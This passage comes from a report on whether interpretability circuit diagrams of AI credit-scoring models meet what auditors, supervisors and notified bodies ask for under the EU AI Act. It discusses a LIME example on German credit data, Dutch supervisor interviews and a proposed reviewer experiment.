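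The article's worked example uses the same German credit dataset as the OSCAL experiment. It applies LIME, a method that fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around a single case. For one applicant, LIME gave a low checking-account balance and young age as the main reasons the model predicted a bad loan. An auditor could use that result to ask whether the lender may lawfully consider age.

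Damen and colleagues also probably swapped the labels for actual and predicted risk in the example, a mistake that no explanation method would reveal. The model correctly classified 148 of 200 test cases (74%), and according to the article, 38 of the errors were good borrowers classed as bad. The results table lists 165 people as actual good risks and 141 as predicted good risks. But 70% of the full dataset are good risks, so a random fifth of it should contain about 140, which is much closer to the predicted figure than to the actual one.

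If so, the 38 errors were bad risks that the model would have approved, not good borrowers it would have refused. The accuracy is 74% either way, and a circuit diagram would look the same, but the bank would need to fix a different problem. An auditor can catch this by comparing the table with the original data.

### What supervisors and notified bodies ask for

No published study appears to have observed supervisors, notified bodies or market surveillance staff reading documentation written for the AI Act, or to have shown them a circuit. This is partly because the duty to write that documentation does not begin until December 2027.

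The closest evidence comes from the Netherlands, where Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 employees of three banks and two supervisory authorities for *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*. They asked which of ten kinds of information supervisors need in order to understand an AI system used for consumer credit, credit risk or detecting money laundering.

The supervisors wanted all ten items of information in every case, including the reasons for an outcome, the training data, the development process and the people accountable for the system. A circuit diagram might help with two of these, the reasons and the inputs behind them, but not with the other eight.

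Kuiper and colleagues emphasise that banks thought supervisors needed less than the supervisors asked for. For consumer credit, however, that difference comes from one bank, which selected six of the ten items, while the other bank selected all ten. The supervisors also had no reason to leave anything out, because asking for an item in an interview takes no effort. They might have asked for fewer items if they had had to read all ten for every model.

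To protect borrowers, one authority relied mainly on checking that banks followed Dutch lending standards, rather than on explanations of their models. These standards limit how much a bank may lend to someone in a given financial position, whatever its model predicts. For systems that detect money laundering, the authority judged case by case whether a bank's explanation was sufficient. Most of the lending models in the study were simple formulas with 10 to 15 variables, so the officials' views may not apply to language models.

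FSI's *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from an institute that supports financial supervisors, described the limited explainability of complex models as a challenge for regulators too. According to CDBF, a Swiss source on banking law, the paper proposes requiring more explanation for a system that affects customers than for an internal chatbot. A loan model would then be among the systems needing the most explanation.

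Notified bodies have experience with medical devices that contain AI, and two of their associations, Team-NB and IG-NB, published a questionnaire for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024). It does not yet cover the AI Act, but Team-NB (2024) sees considerable overlap with existing requirements and plans to revise the questionnaire. According to GMP Compliance's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices*, validation is always necessary under the questionnaire, and notified bodies review the validation as part of the technical documentation.

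During that review, according to slides from BSI, a certification company, a notified body may ask for more evidence or further tests, and must run tests itself if the provider's are unsatisfactory. A company that submits a circuit diagram should therefore be ready to repeat the analysis on cases the assessor chooses. The questionnaire and slides are evidence of what notified bodies request, but not of how they weigh the answers.

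### Comparing the requests with the diagram

The table compares some of these requests with the bank's diagram of fourteen heads.

| Request | Who made it | What the diagram provides | What the bank could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons that suit the reader | The eight experts | Arrows that a specialist can interpret | A sentence stating which credit score would have been enough |
| Methods others can inspect and repeat | Audit practitioners | A result, without the data or settings | The full record of the analysis, and access to the model |
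| Named responsibility | Dutch supervisors | Nothing | A list of who chose the data, approved the model and can overrule it |
| Effects on people | A user of the housing tool | Nothing | Approval rates, repayment records and complaints |

Most of these requests are for documents the bank could start writing now, without any interpretability research. The diagram helps most with the first two requests, and only after someone has explained it in terms the reader understands or added the missing records.

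People's requests are an imperfect guide to what would help them. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) presented its idea for AI-assisted compliance checks to ten experts. The accompanying survey asked about expected benefits and challenges, so it measured expectations rather than results. In the earlier study of biased predictions, people gained little from the explanation method they found easiest to interpret. Supervisors could likewise ask for circuits and then misread them, or dismiss circuits that would have been useful.

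Researchers could test this by planting a fault in a loan model and giving two groups of reviewers compliance files that are identical except that only one includes a circuit diagram. The researchers would count how many reviewers in each group found the fault and how many reported faults that did not exist. A third group could receive a convincing but false diagram, to measure how easily it misled them.

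If 50% of reviewers found the fault without the diagram and 70% found it with the diagram, the study would need about 93 people in each of the first two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about 186 people, more than twice the 81 who took part in the four main interview studies combined.
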